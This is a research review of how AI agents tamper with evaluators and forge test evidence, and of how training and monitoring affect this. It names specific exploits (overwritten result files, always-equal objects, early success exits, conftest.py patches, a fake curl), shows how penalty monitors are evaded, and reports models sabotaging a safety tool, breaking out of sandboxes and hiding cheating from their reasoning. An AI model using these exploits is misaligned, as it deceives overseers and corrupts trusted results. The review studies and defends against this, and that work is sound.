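The 50% rate is hard to apply to other models. A change to `evaluate.py` can be harmless, although the reported metrics in the editable settings tended to exceed the true ones. Oddly, two quite different models both had a rate of 50%. That would happen if one of the two agent programs nearly always edited the evaluator and the other almost never did, but Atinafu and Cohen don't give separate rates for them. The result does show that an agent may edit the evaluator without any hint to cheat if the evaluator is among the files the agent is supposed to improve.

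### Tampering on tasks with an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks they could complete honestly. The agents had to process data and train a model on it, search logs, speed up a program, or reconstruct a dataset from several files. The prompt did not mention evaluation or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the results, and separate rules searched the record of commands and file accesses for cheating. Those rules could flag cheating that gained the agent nothing, so the rates measure attempts rather than successful cheating.

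The cheating rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, 0.9% for GPT-4o, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman sorted the cheating into six categories. Tampering, which meant changing code or other state that the evaluation used, made up 19% of the cheating, or roughly 1% of all runs. It was the most common category for o3. One model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster.

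The largest category, at 31%, was skipping required steps, often by inventing their results. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the submission checker, which required only a model file and three numbers in a report, and then wrote an empty file and plausible numbers. Thaman doesn't call this tampering, but it is the same kind of forgery as overwriting `results.json` in the spam classifier example. If everything in this category were forged evidence, the share of runs with tampering would rise to 2% or 3%.

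The small differences between models are unreliable. Thaman reports 10 instances per model in each task family, with six steps in each family, so a model has at most 60 separately scored steps per family and a single case of cheating would be 1.7%. Yet some rates for individual families are as low as 0.3%, which can't be simple proportions of samples that small. This problem is much too small to explain the gap between the models near zero and those above 10%.

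### Benchmarks that count other kinds of cheating

ImpossibleBench, from 2025, uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any solution that passes must have cheated and no judge is needed. Thaman points out that this doesn't measure how often agents cheat on solvable tasks, because an agent that would never cheat on those may still do so when nothing else can pass.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents ordinary programming problems and left the tests where the agents could edit them. Agents could also write code that returned the answers to the visible tests, which exploits a weak test without forging evidence. To detect cheating, the researchers used hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, the only one of the three methods specific to tampering. The judge worked well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added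 little.

Most of the eight settings in Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, are further from the subject. In one, for instance, a customer-service agent can avoid sending its rating form to angry customers. Two are closer:

- **Sales.** The agent records sales with a tool that adds them up, and it is short of its quota. It can reach the quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that a colleague made.
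- **Data entry.** The agent must submit an answer to every task, but the file describing one task is empty. The prompt says that the grader checks only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

Every model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 cheated most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 cheated least often.

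Roth and colleagues put opportunities to cheat into text games. The agent plays a game such as Wordle and can explore a simulated file system that contains planted shortcuts. A program records whether the agent uses one, so the count doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. However, the definition of cheating includes opening the hidden solution file, even if the agent was only looking around.

Across 12 models, agents exploited a planted bug in 34.8% of runs, read an opponent's instructions in 17.5% and opened the hidden solution in 12.7%. The only shortcut that involved writing was to write to a file whose contents appeared in the opponent's view of the game, which manipulates an opponent rather than a verifier. Agents did this in 3.8% of runs. Seven models never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 31.4% of its runs.

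Chen and colleagues studied whether agents exploit leaked answers, using AgentPressureBench, a benchmark of 34 machine-learning tasks. The agent gets a public test set with its labels, and a simulated user keeps asking for a better score on it for up to 30 rounds. A separate private test set shows whether the model has really improved. They found that in 403 of 1,326 runs, across 13 agents, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut, though the paper's conclusion gives the count as 462. In most of the flagged rounds, the agent had copied the labels into its predictions or trained on them.

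### The latest models

The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

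If each scenario ran five times, every model had about 125 runs. A rate of 0.8% would then be one run, and 4.1% would be about five. The difference between those two rates could easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 50% could not.

Gray Swan's total combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries, so it includes cases that don't involve forged evidence. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Another benchmark, CheatBench, reported a cheating rate of 11% for Opus 5.5 in October and 78% for a Grok model. The two benchmarks agree on which developer's models cheat more, but their rates for a single model differ by a factor of nearly three.

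The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat. It counts any shortcut that the task rules out or was not meant to allow as cheating, such as searching online for an existing solution. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked.

| Study | What counted as cheating | Rate | How much concerns writable evidence |
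|---|---|---|---|
| Atinafu and Cohen | Changing the evaluator, or reading held-out data | 50% of runs | All of it |
| Thaman | Six categories of attempt | 0% to 13.9%, by model | 19% of cases, plus some of the 31% that skipped steps |
| Roth and colleagues | Using any of four planted shortcuts | 8.5% to 28.5%, by model | Almost none |
| Chen and colleagues | Using exposed labels | 30% of runs | Almost none |
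| Gray Swan | Tampering, defeating the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model | Some, within a combined total |

### Access

Reducing what the agent can reach has the most reliable effect. Thaman compared the ordinary environments with hardened ones, in which cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. The share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Thaman also tried each of the four measures separately:

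| Measure | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through each step | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step really took place | 4.4% |
| No access to files unrelated to the task | 4.1% |
| Grader's files protected, with strict reading of outputs | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Each measure alone removed less than half of the cheating. All four together did slightly better than they would have if their effects were independent, which would have left a cheating rate of about 1.3%. The 6.5% rate must cover a different mix of tasks from the main results, since the 13 models' ordinary rates average only 4.6%.

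Hardening an environment can lower the tampering rate without making the model more honest. In one log-search task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, where the honest solution took about eight. After Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task properly, so it was able to do the work without the shortcut. It would presumably take a shortcut again in another environment that offered one.

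### Difficulty

Harder tasks led to more cheating in both experiments that varied the difficulty. Thaman made harder versions with more data, less time and memory, and stricter requirements. The rate rose for all 13 models:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
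| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are small enough that each could be chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi or shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models they tested then used the shortcuts more often.

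Thaman attributes the increase to models cheating when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. This is plausible, but another explanation for at least part of the increase is that agents need more steps to finish harder tasks, which gives them more chances to come across a shortcut. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the ordinary tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The average cheating rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2%, so the rate per tool call hardly changed. The harder versions also contained more decoy files, which Thaman says elsewhere can help an agent cheat.

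A low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones. Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and the rate rose sharply at the fifth step. That step is the first the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't check for itself whether its work will pass. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length.

### Pressure

Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone on three of their tasks, running each of four agents once per task and tone, for 12 runs per tone. When the user politely asked for another improvement, 3 of the 12 runs had used the exposed labels by the fifth round. When the user insistently demanded a higher score, 9 had. The average first use came in round 4 with insistent demands and round 20 with polite requests. When the user swore at the agent, 5 of the 12 runs had used the labels by the fifth round.

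Roth and colleagues found that pressure had little effect. They told agents that they would be rewarded or punished, or that their existence depended on winning, and Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less under this pressure. This is compatible with Chen's result, because Roth and colleagues described the stakes once, at the start of a game, while Chen's simulated user repeatedly rejected the agent's work and named a number that had to go up. An agent can also infer from repeated demands that its honest attempts haven't been enough. The clearest effect in Chen's experiment was on how soon the agents cheated. Under the insistent prompt, they eventually cheated in all 12 runs.

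### Instructions

The most encouraging result on instructions comes from the same 12 combinations. With no warning, agents used the labels in all 12 runs. When the prompt asked them to treat the labels as a held-out test set "rather than training or tuning data", 9 of the 12 still used them, a drop that could be chance. When it forbade using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, only 1 did (the 8.3% that Chen and colleagues report). If the prohibition had no effect, a split as uneven as 12 and 1 would occur about once in 200,000 trials, but the true rate under the prohibition could still be anywhere from below 1% to almost 40%.

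METR, by contrast, found that asking o3 not to cheat on a fine-tuning task had almost no effect, and the cheating rate stayed at 70% or more. The difference could have several causes.

The effect of a warning may depend on what the agent already knew. In AgentPressureBench, the labels were in the workspace and the user wanted a better score on those examples, so without a warning an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to use the labels. The prohibition made clear that it was not. o3 told METR that its plan went against the user's intention, so another reminder gave it little new information.

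**How exactly a prohibition is worded** can affect whether an agent cheats, because "Do not cheat" leaves the agent to decide what cheating is. In one of Chen's cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to locate characters in images of old Japanese texts. It was given the milder prompt, which mentioned training and tuning but not copying. After rereading the prompt, it decided not to train on the labels, then copied them straight into its submission, which scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.01 on the private one. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed using the labels, reread the full prohibition and dropped the idea. But the engineer who repeated METR's task told o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model, and o3 did so anyway, so exact wording can't be the whole explanation.

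Chen and colleagues tested four agents from 2026, while METR's result comes from one model released in 2025. The tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues let an agent make honest progress in small steps, but METR required a large speedup with almost unchanged weights, which is much harder to approach gradually.

The other experiments fall between these two. Roth and colleagues found that telling agents to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it further, but never to zero overall. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a substantial reduction when they forbade the particular exploit or gave the model a way to say it could not do the task.

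An exact prohibition therefore seems worth including, since it takes only one sentence, but the person writing it has to know which shortcut to forbid. The tests by METR and by Chen and colleagues both concerned leaked answers, so they don't show whether such a sentence would stop an agent from editing its evaluator. The obvious next step would be to give the same models both kinds of wording on tasks where they can edit the evaluator.

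### Capability, reasoning and training

In AgentPressureBench, agents that did better on the private test sets also cheated more. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Copying labels takes little skill, but an agent has to notice the labels and see how they could raise the score. Stronger models don't always cheat more, though, as some of the strongest models available have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test.

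More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings on six models, and all six cheated more at the high setting, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. On the sales task, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged invalid sales more often when they reasoned longer, while the Claude models did so less often.

Training appears to matter more. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. The rate was 0.6% for V3, which learned mostly from examples, and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cheating rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. Averaged over their settings, the increase was about 300% on coding tasks and 43%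 on the others.

These comparisons can't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek models also differ in other parts of their later training. Before reinforcement learning, some models were too weak to make progress on the data-entry task, so they could not have cheated on it. Still, both studies found a difference in the same direction, even though they used different tasks and mostly different models.

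### How a small rate adds up

Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes this argument, and it is easy to put into numbers. If an agent cheats with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one case in n tasks is

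1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.008, the agent completes one task without tampering with probability 0.992, and 100 tasks with probability 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 0.45. The chance that it tampers at least once in 100 tasks is therefore about 55%.

| Tasks with a chance to cheat | At 0.8% per task | At 4.1% per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 34% |
| 20 | 15% | 57% |
| 100 | 55% | 98% |
| 500 | 98% | Almost 100% |

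Gray Swan designed its scenarios to contain a temptation to cheat, but many ordinary tasks don't have one. If only one task in ten has one, an agent that completes 100 tasks has 10 chances to cheat, so the first row applies.

The tasks are not independent either. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a continuous memory. Once a model had used the hidden solution, it almost always used it again in later games. The same average number of forged results can therefore be concentrated in fewer projects. More projects would then have none, but a project with one forged result would probably contain others.

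## What does a model learn when it is trained against such a check?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that open models cheated more after reinforcement learning than before it. This is largely because reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A forged pass has the same effect as a real one because both produce the same score. If forging scores higher on average than honest work, training makes forging more common.

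### How forging takes over

Suppose developers train a model on the spam classifier task, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Overwriting `results.json` always passes, while honest work passes in 20% of attempts. At first, the model overwrites the file in only 1% of its attempts.

In 1,000 attempts, the model forges evidence about 10 times, and all of those attempts pass. Of its 990 honest attempts, 198 pass. One simple training method discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the passes in proportion to their numbers. Since 10 of the 208 passes are forged, the model will forge evidence in about 4.8% of its next attempts.

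In general, if p is the probability of forging and s is the success rate of honest work, the next probability is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)s)

The odds of forging, p / (1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of 1/s each round, which is five here.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that forge | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
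| 2 | 20.2% | 36.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 89.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 97.5% | 0.6% |

Developers who looked only at the pass rate would think that training was going very well.

Real algorithms take smaller steps and also improve the model's honest work, so forging spreads more slowly. If 90% of honest attempts succeeded, the odds of forging would grow by only 11% per round, and forging would need about 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that including easier problems in training reduced reward hacking, which fits this calculation.

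Discovery matters because the formula can't increase a probability of zero. A model that forges once in 100,000 attempts has a 1% chance of forging during 1,000 attempts, so it may finish training without being rewarded for it. A model that forges once in 100 attempts will almost certainly be rewarded for it in the same number. A hint in the prompt, a few examples in the training data or practice on a similar exploit can therefore determine whether the model learns to forge.

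In a coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, the submitted code could replace the function that ran the tests. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to do this without hints or examples.

### From flattery to the reward file

In an early experiment on this, published in 2024 as *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. An early task rewarded models for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded them for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the models a task they had not trained on, in which they could edit the code that computed their own reward.

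The trained model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of these, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A control model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference.

The rate was only about 0.14%, and the researchers had designed the sequence of tasks to lead towards this behaviour. But they never rewarded the final step. If they had, training could have increased even a rate this low. In the example above, forging would rise from 0.14% to 81% of attempts in five rounds.

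McKee-Reid et al. (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, reported a similar result for OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. They let it reflect on its earlier attempts at gameable tasks, then trained it on the outputs that scored well. In very rare cases, the trained model edited its own reward function.

### A puzzle with two ways to pass

Researchers can more easily study how forging spreads when they can check with little effort whether each pass is real. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 4 + 8 = 20. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. It can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or making the test always report success.

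The verifier runs the test as the model left it, and training rewards a pass (V). A separate check compares the answer with the original puzzle (G), but its result is not used in training.

They first trained eight models directly on the puzzles. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at solving puzzles.

Developers often start by training a model to imitate a stronger one, so the researchers also collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally cheated, and its forged solutions passed too. Fewer than 200 of the final 15,599 examples, about 1.2%, were forgeries.

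Imitating these examples before training on the puzzles led some of the previously honest models to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of attempts in the final evaluation, but Llama 3.1-8B stayed close to zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The examples seem to have taught a method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always made the test report success. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models that had discovered cheating without examples, always changed the target instead.

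*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles but raised the share of bad examples to 10%. A model trained only on the forgeable reward again learned the exploit quickly. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept cheating low and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true result.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether cheating spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then used a language model to check for solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to satisfy them.

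| Model | Before training | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after imitation alone and 17% after reinforcement learning.

These percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Part of the increase could come from a fall in honest passes, since models that learned to cheat on the puzzles also got worse at solving them. Copying visible answers also exploits a weak test and doesn't forge evidence. If the models learned something general, it was probably a readiness to satisfy whatever check they were given, rather than a habit of editing test files.

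### Anthropic's three exploits and what followed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that much worse behaviour could spread from a few coding exploits. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers first hinted to a model how it could cheat the scoring, and then trained it on real coding tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, list the three exploits:

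- The model returns an object that counts as equal to anything, as o3 did in METR's tests.
- Its code exits with a signal for success before the tests have checked anything.
- It adds a `conftest.py` file that changes the reported result to a pass, like the one Wang and colleagues built to attack SWE-bench.

All three produce a false test result, so they are forged evidence in the strict sense.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

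The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training. Telling it that the exploits were allowed greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against them increased it. One explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to see itself as a rule-breaker, whereas a model given permission learns only to use the exploit. Developers call this method inoculation prompting, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses it to train Claude, in case some exploits go undetected.

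Giving the model permission to forge evidence doesn't stop it from forging during training, however, so it still gets less practice at the real task and the pass rate remains misleading.

### Whether other models respond the same way

In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four open models, using the same three exploits on competitive programming problems. The models consistently learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, even though it included a request not to use them. When the researchers instead put the information in synthetic documents that the models read before training, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. This is good evidence that a planted hint can determine whether a model discovers an exploit.

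The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One version of the smaller Olmo model had an average misalignment rate of 12.8%, but most of this came from a single test, in which an AI trading assistant can advance its own interests by falsely accusing a human colleague. The model made the false accusation in 65% of attempts, while its rates on the other three tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Permission prompts did not clearly help either.

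A second replication came closer to Anthropic's result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, again with hints. Honest work could almost never pass, so s was close to zero, and any forged pass would quickly dominate the formula above. The model became more misaligned as it learned to cheat, but not when the training prompt gave it permission to cheat or when the exploits were removed from the training environment.

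The repaired environment is a useful control because the model and the kind of training were the same in both versions. The difference in behaviour therefore probably comes from the exploits rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission to reward hack before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Permission therefore worked when it was given in the prompt, but not when the researchers tried to teach it through documents beforehand.

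Other forms of transfer also vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of them, GPT-OSS models used the others more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

There is therefore a strong case that training on forgeable checks teaches models to forge, but a much weaker one that it leads to sabotage or malice. Sabotage and malice do emerge in some models, but this depends on details that nobody fully understands. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these include model size, the variety of exploits and how strongly the model already associates cheating with being bad.

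### Flawed environments in Anthropic's own training

The synthetic set-ups don't show how much this matters in ordinary training at an AI company. Anthropic gave some evidence on 31 August 2026, after several incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior".

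Anthropic had already discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview for this reason in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to add needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments before resuming training.

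By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. That figure includes broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, so it doesn't measure how many environments had forgeable evidence. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

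In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments that they knew to be exploitable, to study their combined effect. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to find an answer key. In one simulation, it tried to take over the grader. Elsewhere, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward doing so.

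Hacker-Opus did not become malicious in general. It behaved well in tests that had no clear grader, and the researchers found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage. Anthropic's 2025 model, by contrast, wrote a weak safety tool on purpose. Hacker-Opus fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms a representation of its grader and does what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model can be hard to catch, and Qi and colleagues say that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of the problem.

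Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorized attack in the simulations. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Neither comparison separates the effect of the exploits from the effect of the extra reinforcement learning as cleanly as Jose and Stastny's repaired environment did. A closer control would be to train the same starting model for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments.

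Anthropic also selected every environment in the experiment because it was exploitable, while a normal training mix contains many sound ones. Hacker-Opus shows what substantial reward hacking can do in a large model, but not how much a few missed flaws contribute.

Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, or even of the problems seen in the incidents. In a later assessment, it looked for the source of one of these problems, the model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the tendency had not grown during reinforcement learning. The link between forgeable checks and the real incidents is therefore plausible but unproven.

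### Repairing the check or penalizing the cheating

A developer who finds an exploit can fix the environment so that forged evidence no longer earns reward, or leave it as it is and reduce the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Fixing the environment is usually better, but each environment needs its own fix, while one monitor can cover thousands.

A little more arithmetic shows what a penalty has to achieve. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of forged attempts and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and each flag costs 1 point. In the earlier example, the average rewards become

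forging: 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1

honest work: 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

A monitor that is right 90% of the time is therefore only just accurate enough to remove the advantage of forging. It does better on easier tasks. Wong and colleagues give a similar calculation for their coding environment, where honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a 90%-accurate monitor, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and honest work about 1.25.

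If the monitor stays as accurate as it was before training, doubling the penalty in the example removes the incentive to forge, since forging then earns −0.8 and honest work earns 0. But the penalty applies only to cheating that the monitor detects, so training can favour forms of cheating that it misses. If the monitor came to catch only 30% of forgeries, forging would earn 0.4 even with the doubled penalty, and honest work would still earn 0.

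In experiments by Wong and colleagues, most training runs with ordinary monitors still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked better, even when they were no more accurate at the start, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but also made evasion more likely.

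A model can also conceal its cheating when training does not penalise cheating. In some runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model's written reasoning described an honest solution while its code used an exploit. This mismatch was more common when training discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behaviour, although they compared only a few runs.

Penalties worked well in Countdown-Code, where every way of cheating required editing a file, so a simple comparison with the originals could detect it whatever the model wrote in its explanation. Penalties kept cheating below 20% while allowing honest performance to improve, and the strongest penalty also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. However, they only reduced the reward for a forged pass from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, which is still more than an honest failure earns. On a task with a 20% honest success rate, forging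 would still have earned more on average than honest attempts.

If a file comparison can detect every forgery, the verifier could instead restore the original files and grade the answer properly. So penalizing forgery is safest where the check would probably be easy to fix too.

Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing the forged solutions from the examples the model learned to imitate. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The filtering kept the model from discovering the loophole but didn't close it. Two of the eight original models found the loophole without any examples, so filtering the data can't guarantee the same result for another model.

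Repair also requires people to decide whether each suspicious environment is really flawed, and a poor repair can make the check reject honest work or leave another exploit open. Automation can help, and Zeng and colleagues have used models to find and fix such flaws.

Developers can also use a monitor without putting its verdict into the reward. If it flags an attempt, they can remove the environment from training, repair the check and return to a version of the model from before the exploit spread, much as Anthropic did in February. The monitor can still miss exploits, but training doesn't directly reward the model for getting past it. This works best early on, since in the worked example forging rose from a fifth of attempts to more than half in one round.

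## How can grading state be kept out of the agent's reach?

A verifier is much harder to fool if it accepts only the deliverable from the agent and produces all the evidence itself. In the earlier notation, it should compute V(d, m(d)), where m is the verifier's own measurement, and ignore any evidence e submitted with d.

This rule is easy to follow when the verifier only has to read a file. It is harder when the deliverable is a program, because the verifier usually has to run the agent's code to measure it, without letting that code influence anything except its own output.

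### Where the rule comes from

Security engineers have long handled similar problems with privilege separation. They split a system so that the part handling untrusted input has few rights, while a small trusted part makes the important decisions. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has worked this way since the early 2000s. A low-privilege process handles data from the network and a separate process checks the login, so an attacker who takes over the first doesn't automatically control the second.

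In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba described a related model that ranks programs and data by how trustworthy they are. A program may not write to data ranked above it or read data ranked below it. Many benchmark defences enforce only the ban on writing, for instance by stopping the agent from editing the tests. The SWE-bench harness does this, but it still decides whether the agent passed by reading a log that the agent's code can print to. The ban on reading would rule this out.

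If the verifier strictly followed Biba's rule against reading lower-integrity data, it could not open the agent's deliverable either. A practical verifier therefore needs one controlled exception, a narrow channel whose contents it checks before using them.

Programming contests are the closest precedent, because their graders also run code written by people who may want to cheat. Forišek (2006) suggested in *Security of Programming Contest Systems* designing a contest system like any other secure computer system. In *Security of Grading Systems*, Mareš (2021) described attacks on graders that share a process with the contestant's code, an arrangement the International Olympiad in Informatics had used since 2010.

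In one of Mareš's examples, a program must guess a secret number between 0 and 1,000,000 using at most 20 questions of the form "is the number less than x?". Twenty questions are just enough, since they can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 numbers by repeatedly halving the range. The grader keeps its count of the questions in memory, in the same process as the program. But the program can tell the operating system to duplicate that process, ask a question in the duplicate and send the answer back to the original, where the count hasn't changed. By repeating this, it can ask as many questions as it likes.

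Organisers had tried to prevent such attacks by giving the grader's variables obscure names and putting a secret string in its output. Mareš reports that some contestants still cheated successfully, and thinks more fixes of this kind would be futile. Mareš recommends checking answers outside the sandbox and connecting the sandbox to the trusted code through a narrow, well-defined interface.

Grading files need to be unreadable while a submission is compiled as well as while it runs. C source code can make the compiler copy any file the compiler can read into the finished program. If the expected answers are readable during the build, the submission can carry them into the test.

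These recommendations assume that a contestant submits one program. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a coding agent leaves a whole modified environment, so the designer must also decide which files in that environment count as the submission.

### What each measure blocks

Designers can apply the rule more or less thoroughly. The table starts with the simplest measure and ends with the most thorough.

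| Measure | What it blocks | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tests and answers out of the environment until the agent stops | Reading or editing them in advance | Replacing a program the tests will call, such as `curl` |
| Make grading files read-only | Editing those files | Adding a new file, such as `conftest.py` |
| Run the agent under a restricted user account | Replacing system programs or writing to the score directory | Code in the deliverable that the verifier runs under its own account |
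| Grade declared outputs in a fresh environment | Replaced tools, leftover processes and reward files written in advance | Code in the deliverable that changes the test report |
| Also keep the expected answers and the verdict outside that environment | False test reports | Published answers and weak tests |

Separate user accounts only partly protect grading state. Harbor lets a task's author run the agent under an ordinary account and the verifier as `root`, which has full control of the system. While the agent works, it can't change files that belong to `root`. But if the verifier then loads the agent's code into its own test program, that code also runs as `root` and can change those files during grading, unless the verifier runs the submission under a restricted account too.

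A fresh environment removes most of what the agent prepared, but only if the list of declared outputs is short. When Zeng and colleagues copied a whole project folder into the new container for the Astropy task, they copied the altered tests too. The fresh environment should already contain the software that grading needs. Harbor (2026) recommends this mainly to avoid unreliable installations, but it also removes the download that the fake `curl` exploited on Terminal-Bench.

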